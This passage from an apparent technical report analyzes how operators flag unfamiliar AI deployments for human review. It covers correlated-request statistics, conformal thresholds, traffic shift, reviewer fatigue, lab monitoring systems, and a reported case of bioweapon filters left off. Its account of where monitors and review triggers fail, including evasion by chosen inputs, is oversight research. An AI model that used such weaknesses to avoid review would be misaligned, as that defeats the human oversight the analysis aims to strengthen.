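However, requests within a deployment are not independent. A tool that summarizes Portuguese contracts and one that answers questions about bus timetables may both be thoroughly tested, yet nearly every request to the first may score higher than a typical request to the second. Each score is then the sum of an offset that all requests in the deployment share and a part specific to the request. If the total variance is 1 and the offset contributes ρ of it, any two requests from the same deployment have a correlation of ρ, and the variance of their average is

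ρ + (1 − ρ)/n.

Averaging shrinks only the second term. With ρ = 0.2 and n = 50, the variance is 0.216 and the standard deviation is 0.465, so the detection rate is

Φ(0.74/0.465 − 3.09) = Φ(−1.49), or about 7%.

More traffic barely improves detection, because an unfamiliar deployment has to stand out from ordinary deployments that already differ from one another. At this correlation, 50 requests provide as much information as 4.6 independent ones, and the equivalent number is always fewer than five, however many requests there are. The table gives the detection rate for several correlations, with the false positive rate fixed at 0.1% of deployments.

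| Correlation within a deployment | 50 requests | Unlimited requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 89% | nearly 100% |
| 0.05 | 39% | 59% |
| 0.1 | 18% | 23% |
| 0.2 | 7% | 8% |

Suppose the million daily requests come from 20,000 deployments that send 50 each, and 20 of these deployments are unfamiliar. If requests were independent and the operator set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary deployments, there would be about 40 flags, half of them correct. With a correlation of 0.2 and the same 0.1% rate, there would be about 21 flags, of which one or two would be correct. If the operator ignored this correlation when setting the threshold, they would flag 17% of ordinary deployments, or nearly 3,500.

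The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption. A developer could estimate the real value from tested deployments by comparing how much average scores vary between deployments with how much scores vary within each one. Even a correlation of 0.05 cuts the detection rate to 39%.

Comparing a deployment with its own past removes the shared offset. If the operator subtracts the average of a deployment's first 50 scores from the average of its latest 50, the variance of the difference is 2 × 0.8/50 = 0.032, and the detection rate at the same false positive rate rises to about 85%. This comparison can catch a familiar deployment that changes, but not one that was unfamiliar from its first day. The 85% rate also applies only if the change moves the scores of all the latest requests by 0.74 standard deviations. In the earlier payment example, the suppliers' emails stayed the same when the model gained control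 of the payments, so their scores might not move. If only one request in 50 belonged to the new use, the average would move by about 0.015 standard deviations, which is far too little to detect.

### What the false-alarm bound assumes

An operator can choose a threshold by ranking new scores against those of familiar calibration inputs, as in the conformal p-values described earlier. The resulting limit on false alarms requires the calibration inputs and the new familiar inputs to be exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to arrive in any order (Novello, Dalmau and Andeol, 2024, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*).

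Even then, the limit holds only on average over the calibration samples the operator might have drawn. For any one sample of n inputs and a nominal rate τ, the actual false positive rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is (n + 1)τ rounded down. With 999 calibration prompts and a nominal rate of 1%, the actual rate will usually be between 0.5% and 1.7%, or 4,800 to 17,000 false flags a day in the example. At a nominal rate of 0.1%, the highest calibration score sets the threshold, and the actual rate has about a 14% chance of being more than double the nominal one. Novello and colleagues confirmed the formula on 53 calibration sets of 10,000 house-number photographs each.

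*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) derives a correction for this problem, which gives a confidence bound on any detector's false positive rate at every threshold. It also proves that conformal p-values can control the false discovery rate, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines as the expected share of flags that are wrong. This rate is closer to what a review team cares about, since it describes the inputs sent for review rather than the inputs the model receives.

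The standard way to control the share of flags that are wrong is a procedure that Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995. To keep that share at or below q among m requests, the operator sorts the p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is no more than qk/m, and flags the first k requests. With a million requests, q = 0.5 and a calibration set of 999 prompts, the procedure would usually flag nothing. The lowest possible p-value is 0.001, so at least 2,000 requests would have to share it before any were flagged, and with the AUROC 0.99 detector only about 1,500 do on average. With 99,999 calibration prompts, the same detector would produce about 1,000 flags a day, half of them right. The developer therefore needs a very large sample of familiar prompts, though these are easier to collect than unfamiliar ones.

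The false discovery rate is also an average, so the share of flagged inputs that were flagged wrongly can be higher on a particular day. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) derives upper bounds on the actual share.

### When the traffic changes

New customers, languages and products change familiar traffic, which breaks exchangeability. Conformal p-values are then no longer uniformly distributed, and *Theoretical guarantees for change localization using conformal p-values* (2025) quantifies the departure. Suppose an update to a popular app makes its routine prompts longer and raises all familiar scores by half a standard deviation. Under the bell-curve assumption, a threshold set for a false positive rate of 0.1% now gives 0.48%, and daily false flags rise from about 1,000 to 4,800.

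If the operator knows exactly how the mix has changed, weights can correct for it. *ConfHit* (2026) describes a method by Jin and Candès that weights every input by how much more common its kind is now than in the calibration data. Suppose Spanish prompts were 10 of 100 calibration prompts but are now 40% of the traffic. Each Spanish prompt gets a weight of 4, and every other prompt gets a weight of 2/3. Suppose also that only three calibration prompts, all Spanish, score at least as high as a new Spanish prompt. The new prompt's unweighted p-value is 4/101, or 0.04, so it would be flagged at a threshold of 0.05. Its weighted p-value is (4 + 3 × 4)/(100 + 4), or 0.15, so it passes. The method cannot correct for a legitimate kind of request that is absent from the calibration data, because no finite weight describes the increase.

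Operators can use the same p-values to detect changes in traffic. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) ranks each new score among all the scores so far. Every rank is equally likely until traffic changes, after which the ranks bunch together. But the signal fades as post-change scores accumulate in the comparison set. An operator who recalibrates automatically on recent traffic would therefore eventually stop getting flags about any persistent unfamiliar use, even if nobody had reviewed it. A safer rule is to add a new use to the calibration data only after a person has approved it.

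All of these calculations assume that inputs don't depend on the detector, so its measured accuracy no longer applies when users choose inputs to avoid it.

### Learning the threshold from reviewers

A threshold set on familiar data can let many unfamiliar inputs through. Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025) report in *ASAT* that, on the OpenOOD benchmark with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 32% to 91% of unfamiliar ones. Human reviews can help, since each one shows whether an input was unfamiliar.

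Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, use these answers to keep the missed share of unfamiliar inputs below a limit such as 5%:

1. People label every input at first.
2. Once a threshold exists, people label every flagged input and a random 20% of the rest.
3. The system estimates the missed share at each possible threshold. An unfamiliar input found by a random check counts five times, to stand in for similar inputs that nobody checked.
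4. The system picks the threshold that flags the fewest inputs while an upper confidence bound on the missed share stays below the limit.

They prove that the missed share stays below the limit with high probability, as long as the distributions do not change. The effort required depends heavily on how rare unfamiliar inputs are. The first two columns of the table come from their simulations with a limit of 5%, and the third is the product of the two.

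| Share of inputs that are unfamiliar | Inputs labelled before a safe threshold exists | Unfamiliar inputs among them |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,770 | 354 |
| 10% | 3,549 | 355 |
| 5% | 7,054 | 353 |
| 2.5% | 14,167 | 354 |

The system needed about 354 unfamiliar examples every time. If that holds when one request in a thousand is unfamiliar, people would first have to label about 354,000 requests, which would take 17,700 hours at three minutes each. After that, checking 20% of unflagged requests would add about 190,000 reviews a day. A provider could instead check 1%, or about 9,500 a day. But if the detector missed 50 unfamiliar requests a day, reviewers would find one every two days on average, so the provider would take a long time to notice a change in the share missed.

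A new kind of unfamiliar input can also make the threshold unsafe. Vishwakarma and colleagues tested this by replacing easily detected images with harder ones partway through a stream. Estimates based only on the most recent unfamiliar examples adapted faster, but a short window made them less precise, so people had to review more of the familiar inputs. They also tried the more cautious response of discarding the old examples and labelling everything again when the system detected a change. At a large provider, this could mean sending every request to a person just when an unfamiliar use is spreading.

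Yamada and colleagues retrain the score on the unfamiliar examples reviewers find. In some tests, this raised the share of familiar images that passed without review by more than 40% compared with adjusting only the threshold. But the retrained score became specialized in the kinds of unfamiliar image it was trained on, so when a new kind appeared, it at first missed more unfamiliar images than the fixed score did. Their guarantee assumes that reviewers are always right, and it covers a more cautious version of the method than the one they tested.

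### How well do people review?

That assumption is doubtful when almost every alarm is false. In the example with 50,900 flags, a reviewer who dismissed all of them without reading would be right 98% of the time, so a high rate of correct decisions would not show that the reviewer was paying attention. Similarly, mbgsec (2026) quotes Anthropic's figure that users of Claude Code, a coding assistant, approve 93% of the prompts that ask permission for an action. That rate is consistent with users approving out of habit, though it does not measure how many of those actions they should have refused.

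Psychologists have found that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. In the example, nearly 2% of the flagged requests are unfamiliar, which is close to the rarer condition. If reviewers also missed 30%, they would recognize only 665 of the 950 unfamiliar requests that reached them. The size of the effect could differ for reviewers, because they read prompts rather than search images.

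Hospital staff work with a constant stream of false alarms. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded over 2.5 million alarms from patient monitors in five intensive care units in 31 days. Staff heard an average of 187 alarms per bed per day. The researchers checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms and found that 89% were false. The share is higher still in the top row of the base-rate table, where about 98% of alarms are false.

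Sending uncertain cases to people has worked well in medical imaging, including with Monte Carlo dropout. In *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) used it to decide which retinal photographs a doctor should examine for diabetic eye disease. By referring up to 20% of cases, depending on the network and dataset, they exceeded the accuracy that Britain's National Health Service recommends for screening. The uncertainty also rose on unfamiliar images in some tasks but not others. For the provider in the example, referring 20% of requests would send 200,000 a day to human reviewers.

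A system can also use past cases to learn when a person is likely to do better than the model. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) tested such a system on British breast-screening records in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*. Compared with the usual reading by two clinicians, it cut false positives by 25% without missing more cancers, and reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%.

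Both medical systems had labelled records from the setting where they were tested, and the doctors were trained to answer the question they were asked. A reviewer of an unfamiliar deployment has to judge whether the developer's tests cover it, which may not be clear from a single prompt. In the payment example, a flag on the supplier's email would help only if the reviewer could also see that the model could send money.

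### What triggers review today

The laboratories' own documents describe triggers based mainly on signs of harm. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with known harmful ones. Trained staff then assess the flagged accounts and conversations in context. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) adds user reports as another trigger. According to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, filters block biology responses that look unsafe, which starts an automated review and brings in people "when needed".

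Anthropic also relies on classifiers for specific harms. Its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) says investigators also compare signs of abuse, such as sudden spikes in an account's activity, with typical account use. This resembles comparing a deployment with an ordinary baseline, though the aim is to find misuse. Anthropic's older statement *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* mentions reviews triggered by "rules and thresholds that we continually refine" but does not give the thresholds.

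*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest practice to flagging a whole deployment, a system Anthropic built for a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. A language model summarizes each interaction, then summarizes the summaries, usually for one user at a time, and classifies the overall pattern by how harmful it looks. This can reveal a fraud made up of thousands of innocent-looking clicks. The system is also instructed to flag clearly harmful uses that are missing from its list of known harms, and this is how it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives. A reviewer reads the summary first, then the interactions it cites and a random sample of others. Sumers and colleagues consider it impractical for people to read unflagged traffic at the scale of modern deployments, and they raise privacy concerns.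 Both objections apply to the random checks that Vishwakarma and colleagues need.

Privacy rules also affect who can review a flag. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes the policy for its most capable models. If an organization previously had none of its data retained, Anthropic staff can read its conversations with these models only through a controlled path, for example after an automated flag for potential harm. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced an option that sends flags to the customer's own reviewers. Those reviewers probably know better than Anthropic's staff what the deployment is for, but they are less likely to know which uses Anthropic has tested.

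Some flagged requests are handled automatically, without human review. When a safeguard on Claude Fable 5 flags a request, a weaker model answers it. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of sessions involve no such switch. A false positive rate of a few percent is tolerable when the response is automatic, because each mistake gives one user a somewhat worse answer, but the same rate would overwhelm human reviewers.

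None of these OpenAI and Anthropic documents mentions Monte Carlo dropout or ensemble disagreement as a trigger. They describe the detectors only in general terms, so either company could be using these methods internally, and other developers may work differently. The triggers in these documents would probably miss an unfamiliar use that looks harmless, such as the hospital turning answers about doses into orders.

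A trigger also fails if nobody receives its flags. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant for internal use had stopped the system from blocking harmful biological content and from recording flags, so no reviewer learned of them. When Anthropic later had a Claude model search the conversations, it flagged 1,197 as high risk, about one in 111,000, and 757 of those came from the company's own teams. An operator can test for this failure by regularly sending a request that should raise a flag and checking that the flag reaches the review queue.
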